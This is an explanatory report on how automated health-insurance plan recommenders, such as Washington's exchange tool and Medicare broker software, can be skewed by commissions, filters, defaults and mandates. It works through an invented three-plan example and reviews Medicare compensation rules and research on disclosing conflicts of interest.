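# Whether an automated plan recommender works for the people it advises

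## What a plan recommender does and whose interests it may serve

A plan recommender is software that ranks the contracts or courses of action open to a person, or picks one for them. Recommenders now exist for health insurance plans, electricity tariffs, investment portfolios and medical treatments. The user is the person who will live with the plan. Often someone else pays for the recommender, earns money from what the user picks, or orders its use, and may gain from a choice that is bad for the user.

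Health insurance in the United States is a well-documented case. People without cover from an employer or a public programme can buy it on an exchange, an online marketplace set up under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. CMS, the federal agency in charge, reports in its *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* that 23.1 million people chose an exchange plan for 2026 or were automatically re-enrolled.

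Each plan has a premium, which the user pays whether or not they fall ill, and rules about what they pay for care. The user usually pays all of the year's medical bills up to an amount called the deductible, and then a share of the rest. These payments are called out-of-pocket costs. Plans with low premiums tend to have high out-of-pocket costs, so the cheapest plan for a person depends on how much care they will need, which nobody knows in advance. People often choose badly. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) cites studies in which many people picked a dominated plan, meaning one that is worse in every case than another plan on offer.

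### From the catalogue to enrolment

Washington State's exchange added a recommender called Smart Planfinder to its website in September 2017. Kristin Villas, a policy analyst at the exchange, explained the tool to a Maryland working group in September 2024, as recorded in the Maryland Health Benefit Exchange's *Consumer Decision Support Workgroup Minutes* (2024). Washington was then seeking a supplier for the next version. HigherGov's *Customer Decision Support Solution* lists February 2025 as the planned start of the new contract, so the scoring may have changed since.

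The process starts with a catalogue, the list of plans that the software can recommend. Good scoring cannot make up for plans missing from that list. Washington's exchange had 86 health plans for 2026, according to ACA Signups' *Washington State becomes 14th state to launch 2026 Open Enrollment Window Shopping*. Commercial sites can have much smaller catalogues. Katie Keith, writing for the health policy outlet Tradeoffs, describes a 2021 report by Riaz Ali and colleagues on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The online brokerage tools it covered showed 43% of the available Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, and 65% of the drug plans.

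Filters then remove plans from view. Some filters are unavoidable, since an insurer might not sell plans in the user's county. Others reflect a judgement about what the user needs to see. California's exchange, for example, automatically filters plans based on the user's answers. Washington lets anyone browse the full list.

The recommender then asks the user questions. Washington's tool takes up to five doctors or facilities, up to five prescriptions and an estimate of how much care the user expects to need. Villas warned that five of each may be too few for someone with complex health conditions. The exchange had bought the supplier's base product without customising it.

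The software uses the user's answers to estimate the total yearly cost of each plan. It matches the user's expected use of care to a standard profile, applies each plan's terms to that profile, and adds the premium after subsidies. In 2024 this estimate left out what each plan would charge for the user's particular drugs, even though the user had entered them. The Washington Health Benefit Exchange's tender for the next version requires an out-of-pocket estimate that reflects each insurer's own plan designs.

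Scoring combines the predicted cost with the other attributes. Villas's slides, in the Maryland Health Benefit Exchange's *MHBE 2024 Consumer Decision Support (CDS) Workgroup* (2024), give an illustrative split of 100 points:

- 60 for the estimated total yearly cost
- 10 for the deductible, with an adjustment for expected use of care
- 15 for whether the user's doctors and facilities are in the plan's network
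- 15 for whether the plan covers the user's prescriptions

A plan that earns none of the 15 points for doctors can still come first if it leads by more than 15 points on cost. Some users complained that the site had asked for their doctor and then recommended a plan that did not cover that doctor, and Villas traced the problem to the small share of the score that doctors carry. The Maryland Health Benefit Exchange's *Standing Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) later put the same table of weights forward for discussion as a possible baseline for Maryland's own recommendations, which are planned for 2027.

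The software ranks the plans by score, and the display determines how much of that ranking reaches the user. In Washington up to three plans appear at the top with a "Smart Choice" badge. What comes below them does not follow the score. For people with incomes up to 250% of the federal poverty level, the next plans are the standard Silver ones, then other Silver plans, then standard plans at other levels, and then everything else, with each group in order of premium. (Exchange plans carry metal names. Bronze plans have low premiums and high out-of-pocket costs, Gold plans the reverse, and Silver plans lie between. A "standard" plan follows a benefit design common to all insurers.)

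A default is what happens if the user does nothing. Until 2021, shoppers in Washington had to opt in to the recommender. Since then, it has been the default for people with an account, who go to it automatically after their eligibility for subsidies is checked, unless they opt out. Those who opt out see plans in order of premium.

The last stage is enrolment. In the 2024 enrolment period, about 40% of the enrollees who used the tool chose a badged plan, including 57% of new customers and 36% of returning ones. These figures do not measure the tool's influence, because some of those people would have picked the same plan without a badge. The exchange also renews existing customers automatically. If an insurer leaves a county, the exchange can move its customers to a different insurer's plan, and customers who never log in get a plan determined by rules instead of a recommender. The Washington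 State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *About mapping hierarchy* sets out those rules.

### The parties

Several organisations are involved in producing a recommendation. The operator runs the recommender and offers it to users, and suppliers provide the software or the data. In Washington the operator is the exchange. The Washington Health Benefit Exchange's *Shop With A Little Help From Your Medical Trends* (2018) explains that, at the launch, GetInsured supplied the recommender, BetterDoctor supplied the directory of doctors, and the consultancy Deloitte connected both to the website. Any of them can introduce an error. Faulty directory data led the tool to list some doctors as covered by plans that did not cover them, and some users learned this after enrolling on the tool's advice.

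A payer is any party, other than the user, that funds the recommendation or whose money depends on it. Insurers are payers when they pay an agent or broker a commission for each person who enrols. Governments can be payers too. Washington State subsidises premiums on standard Silver and Gold plans, so its spending depends on which plans people choose.

A mandating party, which may be an employer, an insurer or a government, orders the recommender's use or sets its aims. The State of South Dakota, for example, issued a tender for a tool to help its employees choose a health plan, and required the tool's logic to account for out-of-pocket expenses, past insurance claims and employee contributions. One body can have more than one role. An employer that orders such a tool and also pays part of its employees' medical bills is both mandating party and payer.

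Economists analyse arrangements like these in terms of principals, who have a task done for them, and agents, who do the task and may have other interests. A homeowner who hires an estate agent is a principal who wants the best price, but the estate agent keeps only a small percentage of any increase and may prefer a quick sale. A broker with a recommendation website has two principals: the user, who wants a suitable plan, and the insurer, which pays the commission. GetInsured's customer was the exchange, so people shopping for insurance depended on the exchange to ask for the right product. The interests that matter are those of the organisations that design the software, buy it and pay for its results, since the software has no stake of its own.

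### Stated, written and effective objectives

The word "objective" has three senses here, and confusion between them causes much of the disagreement about whether a recommender works for its users.

A recommender's stated objective is what its operator says it is meant to do. Washington's original goal was to help customers find the best plan for their needs and budget. Under the Washington Health Benefit Exchange's 2024 tender, *Customer Decision Support Solution for Health Plan Recommendations*, the new tool should reduce costly mistakes, account for how much risk a customer will tolerate, and make new customers more likely to enrol at all. These aims can conflict. Showing a low-premium plan at the top of the page may persuade a hesitant shopper to enrol, even if that plan is wrong for them.

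The written objective is the score or training target that the software contains, which in Washington was the point system. Someone had to choose to count a doctor for 15 points and cost for 60, because "best plan for needs and budget" does not determine those numbers. Bundorf and colleagues argue that any recommender's makers must take a position on what the right choice is, and that a single set of weights imposes this position on users whose preferences differ. Learning the weights from the choices of similar customers instead, they argue, reproduces those customers' mistakes.

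The effective objective is the goal that best explains what the whole system recommends, including its filters and defaults. According to Villas, Washington's score does not favour any metal level, and standard plans earn no points for being standard. But the display order does favour standard plans, which someone who read only the scoring code would miss. Her slides openly describe this ordering as a way to encourage enrolment in those plans.

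Misspecification is a difference between the written objective and the user's welfare, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, before Washington introduced its premium subsidy, the tool tended to recommend Bronze plans to people on low incomes who expected to need little care. Their estimated yearly cost was mostly premium, so the plan with the lowest premium usually ranked first. Yet the federal government reduces out-of-pocket costs for people on low incomes only if they choose a Silver plan, and Villas thought Silver would probably have served them better. No payer had to interfere for this to happen. The subsidy later made Silver plans cheaper, and recommendations for non-standard Bronze plans fell sharply. Because the score depends on premiums after subsidies, a payer can change what the tool recommends without changing the software.

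Misspecification often comes from using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. For example, a directory entry is a proxy for whether a doctor will accept the plan, and the user's guess about future visits is a proxy for medical need. Proxies are unavoidable, and a good one does little harm.

Steering means moving users towards an option because it benefits someone else. It is harder to establish than misspecification because it depends on why users are being moved. Washington's display order moves people towards standard plans, but the state subsidy often makes those plans cheaper for users, so the order alone doesn't show whether this is steering.

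### A menu of three plans

The plans in the menu below are invented to illustrate these terms. The example has one user, who will have a healthy year with probability 0.8 and an ill year with probability 0.2. The insurer pays the commission to the recommender's operator.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $1,200 | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| Out-of-pocket, healthy year | $600 | $300 | $100 |
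| Out-of-pocket, ill year | $6,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Total cost, healthy year | $1,800 | $2,300 | $3,000 |
| Total cost, ill year | $7,200 | $4,500 | $3,900 |
| Expected yearly cost | $2,880 | $2,740 | $3,180 |
| Commission | $100 | $100 | $400 |

The expected yearly cost is the premium plus the average of the two out-of-pocket amounts, weighted by their probabilities. For Plan A it is $1,200 + 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $2,880. Plan B has the lowest expected cost, at $2,740.

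Regret is the amount of money by which the recommended plan is worse for the user than the best available plan, on a stated measure. Measured by expected yearly cost, the regret is zero for Plan B, $140 for Plan A and $440 for Plan C. The measure has to be fixed before the year begins, because in four years out of five a user on Plan B will pay $500 more than Plan A would have cost, even though Plan B was the right recommendation given the information available.

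Suppose the operator's stated objective is to find the best plan for the user. A site that lists plans by premium, as Washington's does for people who opt out, puts Plan A first. This treats premium as a proxy for total cost, but Plan A costs the user an average of $140 a year more than Plan B. Software that minimises expected cost recommends Plan B if its prediction is sound. Plan B is cheapest only when the chance of an ill year is between about 16% and 54%. Plan A is cheapest below that range and Plan C above it, so software that put this user's risk at 10% would wrongly recommend Plan A even though its scoring method had no fault.

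If a filter then drops every plan with a commission under $200, only Plan C remains. The written objective is still to minimise expected cost, with no term for commission, but the system now recommends the plan that costs the user $440 more and earns the operator $300 more. The filter has made the operator's income part of the effective objective.

A recommender without such a filter could also recommend Plan C. Plan C has the smallest bill in an ill year, so a user who could not come up with $4,500 might reasonably prefer it. Expected costs cannot reflect that preference, though risk-adjusted costs can. Software that greatly overestimated the user's chance of illness would also choose Plan C. An observer who sees only one recommendation to one user cannot tell these explanations apart.

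## Finding out who pays for and who commissions the recommender

Reading the contracts behind a recommender can rule out some explanations for an expensive recommendation before anyone tests the software. A difference in commission cannot be the reason if the operator earns the same amount from every plan, but a plan that earns it $300 more than the others should be examined more closely.

### Listing the payments and the powers

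An investigator starts by listing every organisation that funds, commissions, builds or runs the recommender. For each one, the investigator records what money it receives, whether that money varies with the plan the user chooses, and which parts of the system it can change.

| Payment or power | Does it vary with the plan chosen? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Commission per sale | Yes, if insurers or types of plan pay different amounts, or some pay nothing | The rate for every plan in the catalogue |
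| Renewal pay | Yes, if rates differ; it also rewards keeping users where they are | Renewal rates, and what happens to them when a user switches |
| Marketing and administrative money | Often, because insurers may pay it per enrolment | Every contract with an insurer outside the commission schedule |
| Bonus for reaching a sales target | Yes, most strongly just below the target | Targets and dates |
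| Pay per click or per lead | It varies with the listing the user opens, even if they never enrol | The price each insurer pays |
| Ownership | Yes, if the owner also sells some of the plans | Ownership records, investors included |
| Flat fee from the user or an employer | No | The contract and the grounds for renewing it |
| Public contract | Not if the price is fixed, though performance targets can change that | The tender, targets and penalties |
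| Control of the catalogue, filters, order or default | This is a power, which matters if its holder gains from some plans | Who approves changes |

The list should also cover the choice to buy nothing and the plans missing from the catalogue. A commission of $100 on every plan favours none of them, but it still rewards the operator for enrolling someone who would do better to keep their present cover. Independent Medicare agents work with several insurers, but often not all of them. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, these agents earn money only when someone enrols with an insurer they have a contract with.

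A company and its staff can have different incentives. GoHealth (2024), an online Medicare broker, says its agents get paid for completing a plan check even if the user already has the best plan. That gives agents less reason to push for a switch. But insurers' payments to brokers depend on people enrolling and staying enrolled, as AARP's *What to Look for in a Medicare Agent or Broker* explains. The agent's pay and the company's revenue therefore need separate entries.

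The same goes for a software supplier and its customers. ConnectureDRX and HealthcareGPS (2026) announced MedicareCopilot, a tool that scores plans for agents on 12 factors, weighted by the client's medicines, doctors and budget. The same workspace handles enrolment and commissions. Even if commission is not one of the 12 factors, the agent reading the scores may know what each plan pays. An inventory that covered only the supplier would miss the agent's commission, which is the most important payment.

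Medicare insurers must tell CMS each July what they will pay independent agents, and CMS publishes the figures before the enrolment season. But an insurer may report a range, which can hide a plan for which it pays agents nothing. Mulcahy (2026), in the CMS memo *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates, Referral/Finder's Fees, Submissions*, asks insurers to report the actual amount for each plan and to flag any plan for which they pay nothing. This reporting is voluntary and CMS will not publish it, so an investigator has to get those numbers from the operator. If the operator won't disclose a payment, the investigator should record it as unknown, because a zero would make the system look less influenced by payments than the evidence supports.

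### What a commission does to a recommendation

Suppose a recommender gives each plan this score:

score = −(user's expected yearly cost) + *w* × (commission)

Here *w* is the commission weight, the number of dollars of user loss that one dollar of commission offsets in the score. Commission has no effect at *w* = 0, and at *w* = 1 a dollar for the operator counts as much as a dollar for the user. The table applies this score to the invented menu from the previous section, in which Plans A and B each pay a commission of $100 and Plan C pays $400.

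| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | −2,880 | −2,740 | −3,180 | Plan B |
| *w* = 1 | −2,780 | −2,640 | −2,780 | Plan B |
| *w* = 2 | −2,680 | −2,540 | −2,380 | Plan C |

Plan C costs the user $440 more than Plan B and pays the operator $300 more. It replaces Plan B once 300*w* exceeds 440, or when *w* is above about 1.47. Plan A never replaces Plan B, because it pays the same commission and costs the user more.

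The threshold of 1.47 applies to a user with a 20% chance of an ill year. For a user whose chance is *p*, Plan C costs 700 − 1,300*p* dollars more than Plan B on average. At *p* = 0.5 the difference is only $50, and a commission weight of 0.17 is enough to change the recommendation to Plan C. A recommender with a weight of 0.5 would start recommending Plan C at a 42% chance of an ill year, although the plan is in the user's interest only above 54%.

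No user in this example loses more than *w* times the difference in commission, which is $150 when *w* is 0.5. Small weights therefore harm people for whom two plans are nearly tied, and an observer is least likely to object to the choice in those cases. The total loss can still be large. If 100,000 people lost an average of $75 each, together they would lose $7.5 million a year, and the operator would collect an extra $30 million in commission.

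A filter that removes low-commission plans has no such limit, and would leave Plan C on top however much better Plan B was for the user. A commission weight therefore summarizes some systems well but others poorly. The weight also need not appear in the code. A sales manager who approves a new display order after looking at last month's revenue can produce the same recommendations as a programmer who set the weight to 1.5.

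### Why companies pay for advice

Commissions are common even though people in the trade know they can distort advice. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) explains this with a model in which an agent has to find customers and also advise them on whether the product suits them. Misselling means selling a product to someone it does not suit.

The company cannot easily watch the agent look for customers, so it pays the agent for sales. A larger commission makes the agent search harder, but it also makes selling to unsuitable customers more tempting. The company loses money from misselling, for example through penalties, but it would also lose money if it cut the commission and attracted fewer customers. It sets the commission to balance these losses, so some misselling can remain even if the company would prefer none. How much remains depends on how the company organises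 its sales, how steeply pay rises with sales and how visible the commissions are.

In an early version of *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (2009), Inderst and Ottaviani give two reasons why customers don't simply pay the adviser themselves. Some customers naively take the advice at face value, and the seller can profit from their trust. Others expect bias, yet commissions can arise even when the parties have designed the contract efficiently. In the published version (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani argue that commission can motivate the adviser to find out which product suits the customer. A flat fee paid in advance gives the adviser the same income whether or not they do that work.

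A flat fee may not solve the problem. A software supplier on a fixed contract has no reason to favour Plan C, but it may also have little reason to keep its directory of doctors up to date. Washington's exchange had faulty directory data even though insurers did not pay per recommendation. A buyer that pays a flat fee still has to check the supplier's work.

The difficulty is greatest for tasks that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the bonus would raise measured output. A recommender's operator can count enrolments the same day, but it may take a year to learn whether a plan suited the user, and usually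 nobody checks. Paying per enrolment therefore encourages the operator to work on a smooth checkout rather than on questions about rare drugs, even if every insurer pays the same amount.

### Several payers at once

A broker's website typically receives offers from many insurers. Economists call this common agency, after a 1986 paper of that name by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, in which several principals each offer the same agent a payment scheme without coordinating, and the agent responds to all the offers together. If the insurers behind Plans A and B raised their commissions to $400, every plan in the menu would pay the same, and the recommender would choose Plan B however much weight it gave to commissions. Differences between commissions tilt the recommendation, so an investigator learns little from the size of one commission alone.

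Users normally don't offer the operator money. In principle, the user in the example could pay the operator $300 to recommend Plan B and still come out $140 ahead. But they would already have to know that Plan B was the best plan, which is what they came to the recommender to find out.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study product providers that compete for an adviser's favour by paying commissions. In their model, commissions can be beneficial because they make the adviser respond to differences in the providers' costs. A provider with lower costs earns more on each sale and can afford a higher commission, which moves customers towards the product that uses fewer resources. Ottaviani says in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* that competition through commissions "adds efficiency".

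Users may not benefit from that efficiency. An insurer can also afford a high commission because its premium is high or because its plan pays for less care, and an outsider can't tell which from the commission alone. The argument is a reason to compare the plans before condemning the payment, but it doesn't justify recommending a plan that costs the user $440 more.

Honda and Inderst (2017), in *Nonlinear Incentives and Advisor Bias*, find that advice can be biased even between two equally placed competing firms if pay is non-linear, meaning that the amount per sale changes with the number of sales. Suppose an insurer pays $100 per enrolment and a $20,000 bonus when the operator reaches 500 enrolments. The 500th sale is then worth $20,100. With one day left and 499 sales made, even an operator that cared a great deal about its users would be tempted to recommend that insurer's plans. The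 average commission over the year, about $140, would not reveal this incentive.

### When reputation and competition hold bias back

An operator that wants repeat business has a reason to give good advice. Bar-Isaac (2009), commenting on the work on paying for advice, describes a trade-off between the reputational cost of a bad match and the higher commission on one of the products.

Suppose the operator gains $300 now by recommending Plan C, but loses $500 in future commission if the user discovers that the recommendation was bad and leaves. Steering the user is then profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 60%. A chance that high is hard to imagine in health insurance. A healthy user spends $3,000 in the year on Plan C and would have spent $2,300 on Plan B, but would notice only by working out what the bill would have been under Plan B. An ill user pays $600 less on Plan C than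 on Plan B, and so may be grateful for the recommendation even though it was bad advice.

Reputation works better when results arrive quickly, when users can compare their results with other people's, and when the operator expects the same users to return. A user who finds in January that their doctor isn't in the network will complain, but other errors can go unnoticed for years.

Competition between recommenders helps if users can tell a good one from a bad one. Competition between insurers can cancel the bias if they match each other's commissions, though users may pay for those commissions through higher premiums. Neither kind of competition helps a user much if their employer has chosen a single tool for everyone.

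### Mandates without commission

A recommender that earns no commission can still serve someone other than the user. An employer may want to spend less on medical care, a state may want more people covered by the deadline, and a government agency may want shorter phone queues. These aims belong in the inventory with the payments, because each can give the body that ordered the tool a reason to prefer one plan or one way of handling a user.

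The same formula applies, with the mandating party's saving in place of commission. Suppose an employer pays $5,000 a year for a worker on Plan A, $5,900 on Plan B and $6,800 on Plan C. Moving the worker from Plan B to Plan A costs the worker $140 and saves the employer $900. A recommender that gave the employer's savings a weight of just 0.16 would recommend Plan A. Since employers and governments often pay most of the bill, even a small weight on their savings can outweigh a difference that matters to the user.

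This is sometimes legitimate. Taxpayers fund part of the cover, and a state may openly decide that a recommender should avoid plans that waste public money. Users should then be able to find out that public spending affects the score, and how much weight it carries. A goal of enrolling people quickly is harder to detect, because it may appear as fewer questions, a prominent default or a target for completed applications, none of which refers to any plan.

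A request from CMS, which runs Medicare and oversees the exchanges, shows how one project can combine several such aims. CMS's *AI Tools for Medicare Experience Modernization* (2026), published on 17 February, asked companies to describe AI products that could help people choose Medicare plans. The choice is difficult. MedPAC (2024), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counted an average of 41 Medicare Advantage plans available to each person, from eight insurers. CMS wanted recommendations based on people's medical claims, medicines and preferred doctors, along with chatbots and voice advisers available at any hour. It also wanted to automate routine calls and have AI analyse the quality of every call, according to Raths (2026) in *CMS RFI Offers View of How AI Could Impact Medicare Experience*.

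The goals of giving personal recommendations and reducing calls to staff can conflict. A supplier can report within a week what share of calls never reached a person, but evidence on whether the plans fit would take a year or more. If the eventual contract paid for fewer calls to staff but not for suitable plans, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis would predict a system that is better at keeping callers from staff than at recommending suitable plans. Under the request, complex cases should go to human staff, so much would depend on how the software classified cases as complex.

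On conflicts of interest the request was strict. Companies had to show that they were organisationally independent, according to TechTarget's *CMS solicits information on AI tools for Medicare plan selection*. The Medicare Rights Center (2026), a charity that counsels people on Medicare, quotes the list of "Prohibited Affiliations". It covers:

- insurers that offer Medicare products
- agencies and brokerages that earn commission on Medicare plans
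- field marketing organisations, which recruit and support agents, and other agencies that live on sales commissions
- any entity with a financial incentive to steer people towards particular plans or insurers

The charity welcomed the list but also wanted suppliers to have no financial ties to plans or health systems, including through private equity, and to disclose their owners and other customers. A software company that earns no commission can still depend on an insurer that buys its other products. The last item on the list might cover such a company, but only if someone checks.

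None of this tests whether the agency itself is independent. The Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Statement in Opposition to Using AI-Driven Tools for Medicare Beneficiary Decision-Making* (2026) argues that official communications have favoured Medicare Advantage and warns that an AI tool could do the same. It calls for any tool to be neutral between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, and for CMS to withdraw the tool at once if evidence of steering emerges. It is reasonable to build this objection into a test, since even an independent supplier would follow whatever aims the agency wrote into the contract. But the objection is weak evidence of what a future tool would do, because no tool exists to examine.

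The request, which was not an invitation to bid, closed on 31 March. The clearest public follow-up was a letter from a senior CMS official, which Rupe (2026) described in June in *CMS*, a report for the trade site InsuranceNewsNet. The official wrote that CMS does not use AI to enrol people automatically in private Medicare plans and has no plans to. The agency may later use AI to answer questions and help people compare and choose plans, and it does not intend to remove brokers.

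A contract for the exchanges suggests how CMS may buy such systems. In *Oran Inc., with Tyrula LLC as CTA Teammate, Awarded CMS FFM Agent/Broker* (August 2026), Oran Inc. and Tyrula LLC announced that they would rebuild the service that connects users of HealthCare.gov, the federal exchange website, with agents and brokers. The government will own the software and pay a fixed price, so the suppliers have no stake in which plan anyone picks. The agents who receive the referrals may well have one, so the inventory has to cover more than the public contract.

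### Medicare's rules on pay

Nearly one in three people on Medicare use an agent or broker to help them find a plan, according to AARP's *Medicare Relaxes Rules for Agents, Brokers Before Open Enrollment This Fall*. Section 1851(j)(2)(D) of the Social Security Act requires the government to issue guidelines on agents' pay, so that they have an incentive to enrol people in the Medicare Advantage plan "intended to best meet their health care needs", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Against Medicare Plans, Brokers Leaves Consumers Unsure* (2025).

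Regulators control commissions mainly by capping them. For 2027, Mulcahy's memo caps what an insurer may pay an independent agent for a new Medicare Advantage enrolment at $725 in most of the country and $902 in California and New Jersey. The cap for each renewal year is about half as much, $363 in most of the country. For a stand-alone drug plan, which people combine with traditional Medicare, the caps are $130 for a new enrolment and $65 for each renewal year.

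If every insurer paid the maximum commission, an agent would have no financial reason to prefer one Medicare Advantage plan to another. The agent would still earn $595 more by enrolling someone in Medicare Advantage than by selling them a drug plan. Commission on a Medigap policy, a private supplement to traditional Medicare, may narrow this gap. AIR's *Enrollment, Agents, and Brokers* (2026) also finds that agents are paid much more for Medicare Advantage. With a $595 difference, a recommender with a commission weight of 1 would recommend Medicare Advantage even if it left the user up to $595 worse off. The cap on commissions therefore reduces bias mainly between similar plans, and does little to reduce it between public and private cover.

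It also sets no minimum. Fortune reports that five large insurers stopped paying commission on some of their Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealthcare did so for 100 plans in 20 states, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Agent groups urge feds to stabilize MA as another carrier cuts commissions*. The commissions on two Medicare Advantage plans can therefore differ by the full $725. An insurer that no longer wants customers for a plan can discourage agents from mentioning it, even if it is the best plan for some of the people who ask.

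Nebraska's insurance director complained about this. CMS (2026) replied that insurers and agents settle the amounts by contract, within the cap. The agency also forbids agents who sell Medicare Advantage for insurers from charging people for help in choosing a plan. An agent who recommends a plan without commission may therefore earn nothing, although a separate state licence for insurance consultants might allow a fee. Several states have taken a different approach, issuing bulletins on unfair practices in this market. CSG Actuarial, a data company for the insurance trade, lists bulletins from Delaware, Idaho, North Dakota and New Hampshire, and says that insurers generally may not cut agents' pay in the middle of a year.

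Another gap is that insurers pay marketing organisations outside the commission, for services such as training and technology. In *Proposed Medicare Advantage regulations would impact broker, FMO compensation*, Rupe cites an industry figure of $200 to $300 per person enrolled. According to a policy expert cited by Bloomberg Law, CMS feared that such "administrative" payments could cover things like golf parties and trips. The Justice Department's suit against the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote also concerns payments of this kind. The brokers deny wrongdoing.

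CMS tried to close the gap in April 2024. Its new rule counted administrative payments as part of an agent's compensation and limited them to $100, according to the National Law Review. It also barred contract terms that could stop an agent from objectively recommending the best plan. A federal judge in Texas suspended these parts of the rule before they took effect and struck them down on 18 August 2025.

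The cap on commissions remains in force for now. According to Mulcahy's memo, the court removed only the 2024 changes, leaving the earlier rules in place, and the government did not appeal. *Medicare Advantage Agent and Broker Agreements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports the judge's view that CMS may regulate how insurers use compensation but may not set rates. An insurer or broker could try to use that reasoning against the cap. The limit on administrative payments is gone, so an investigator cannot assume that $725 is everything an insurer pays for a sale.

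In the memo, CMS also warns insurers that putting a decision tool in front of their enrolment forms could be misleading if people must go through several screens to reach a form, and that a tool offering only some of the insurer's plans could break the rules. It suggests a direct link to the application for people who do not want the tool.

### The rule for exchange websites

A web-broker is a broker whose website people can use to choose an exchange plan. The federal regulation (eCFR, *Ability of States to permit agents and brokers and web-brokers to assist*, as of June 2026) bars the site from recommending a plan, advertising it or giving it a better position because of compensation the broker receives from insurers. The site must let users see every plan on the exchange, and must clearly explain the reasons for its recommendations and the method behind its default display.

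The rule requires *w* to be zero in the formula. It would forbid the filter that left only Plan C, both because the filter depends on commission and because it hides the other two plans. Unlike the Medicare cap, which limits payments but not how plans are ranked, the exchange rule doesn't limit payments, so the website's operator may still earn more from one plan than from another.

The wording covers recommendations "based on" compensation, which leaves room for dispute. Suppose a web-broker trains its software on past sales by its commissioned agents to predict which plan a user will buy. The software contains no commission figures, but it could reproduce the agents' preferences. An explanation that the site "recommends plans that people like you chose" would be accurate but would not reveal where the pattern came from. Settling such a case would take evidence of the kind found in audit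 records, which the regulation requires web-brokers to keep for at least ten years and allows the government to inspect. The rule gives outsiders a clear standard to test a site against, but it doesn't prove that any given site complies.

### Telling users about the conflict

Many rules allow the payment but require someone to tell the user about it. Since 2022, brokers who sell only some of an area's Medicare Advantage plans have had to say so on sales calls. Until this autumn, they had to say it in the first minute, and to mention the State Health Insurance Assistance Programs (SHIPs), whose counsellors take no commission.

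From 1 October 2026, the broker may make the statement later, as long as it comes before any discussion of a plan's benefits. The statement need not mention SHIPs, but it must still refer to Medicare's own website and telephone line. KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the agency made the change because SHIP volunteers may lack the expertise for complicated plans, while the telephone line's staff have standard training and are available at all hours. AARP reports that MedPAC opposed the change, arguing that SHIPs go into more depth. Few people used SHIPs even under the old rule. In a 2022 Commonwealth Fund survey, about 4% of those who chose Medicare Advantage had used a SHIP counsellor, and 9% had used Medicare's website or telephone line.

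Users learn from the statement that some plans are missing, but not what the broker earns from the rest. There is good evidence that a fuller warning can go wrong too. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Other students, who had a closer look, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The estimators knew about this second group's conflict of interest in half of the cases where it existed.

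| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | about $16 | about $14 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Conflict, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they did not know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, more than the extra $3 or so that the estimators took off. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because they felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

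In a later experiment, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let the people receiving advice penalise a biased adviser, at a cost to themselves, and found that disclosure then reduced bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it. Disclosure seems to do more good when it changes what the adviser agrees to than when it leaves the user to correct for the bias.

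Learning of an adviser's conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow the advice, even though they trust it less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people felt more pressure to comply after the conflict was disclosed, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. This effect is probably weaker for a recommender than for a broker on the telephone, because a website cannot be offended. The people who set the recommender's weights may still feel freer to favour a payer once the site carries a warning.

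Disclosure can also distract people from the price. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo (2004), economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two loans. Without a notice about the broker's pay, about nine in ten identified the cheaper loan. When the cheaper loan came from a broker and a notice disclosed the broker's pay, only about two-thirds did, because many mistook the pay for an extra cost.

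A notice that the site "may receive compensation from insurers" gives the user no way to judge how much to discount the advice. In the example, a more useful notice would state that Plan C costs this user about $440 a year more than Plan B and earns the site $300 more. That notice would depend on the operator calculating the user's expected cost honestly, which the user can't easily check.

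## Choosing a measure of what is good for the user

Each plan in the invented menu is best by a different measure. Plan A has the lowest premium, Plan B the lowest expected cost and Plan C the lowest cost in an ill year. An operator that wanted the $400 commission on Plan C could recommend that plan to everybody and explain afterwards that it protects people from large bills. A hostile tester could look at the same recommendations, choose expected cost as the measure, and report that users lose $440 a year. Neither claim is good evidence if the person making it chose the measure after seeing the result.

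A tester should therefore write the measure down before running the recommender. The tester should specify which costs and benefits count, what the user could have known when choosing, how to treat risk, and what dollar value to give things without a price, such as keeping one's current doctor.

### From the premium to the expected cost

The premium is a sound measure only between plans with the same cover. Otherwise a plan that covered almost nothing would usually come first.

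Expected total cost also includes out-of-pocket payments, and it takes much more work to calculate. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, calculated it for Medicare's stand-alone drug plans. They used pharmacy records to see which drugs each person had bought, then applied the rules of every plan in the person's area to those purchases. This gave a cost for the chosen plan and for each plan the person had turned down.

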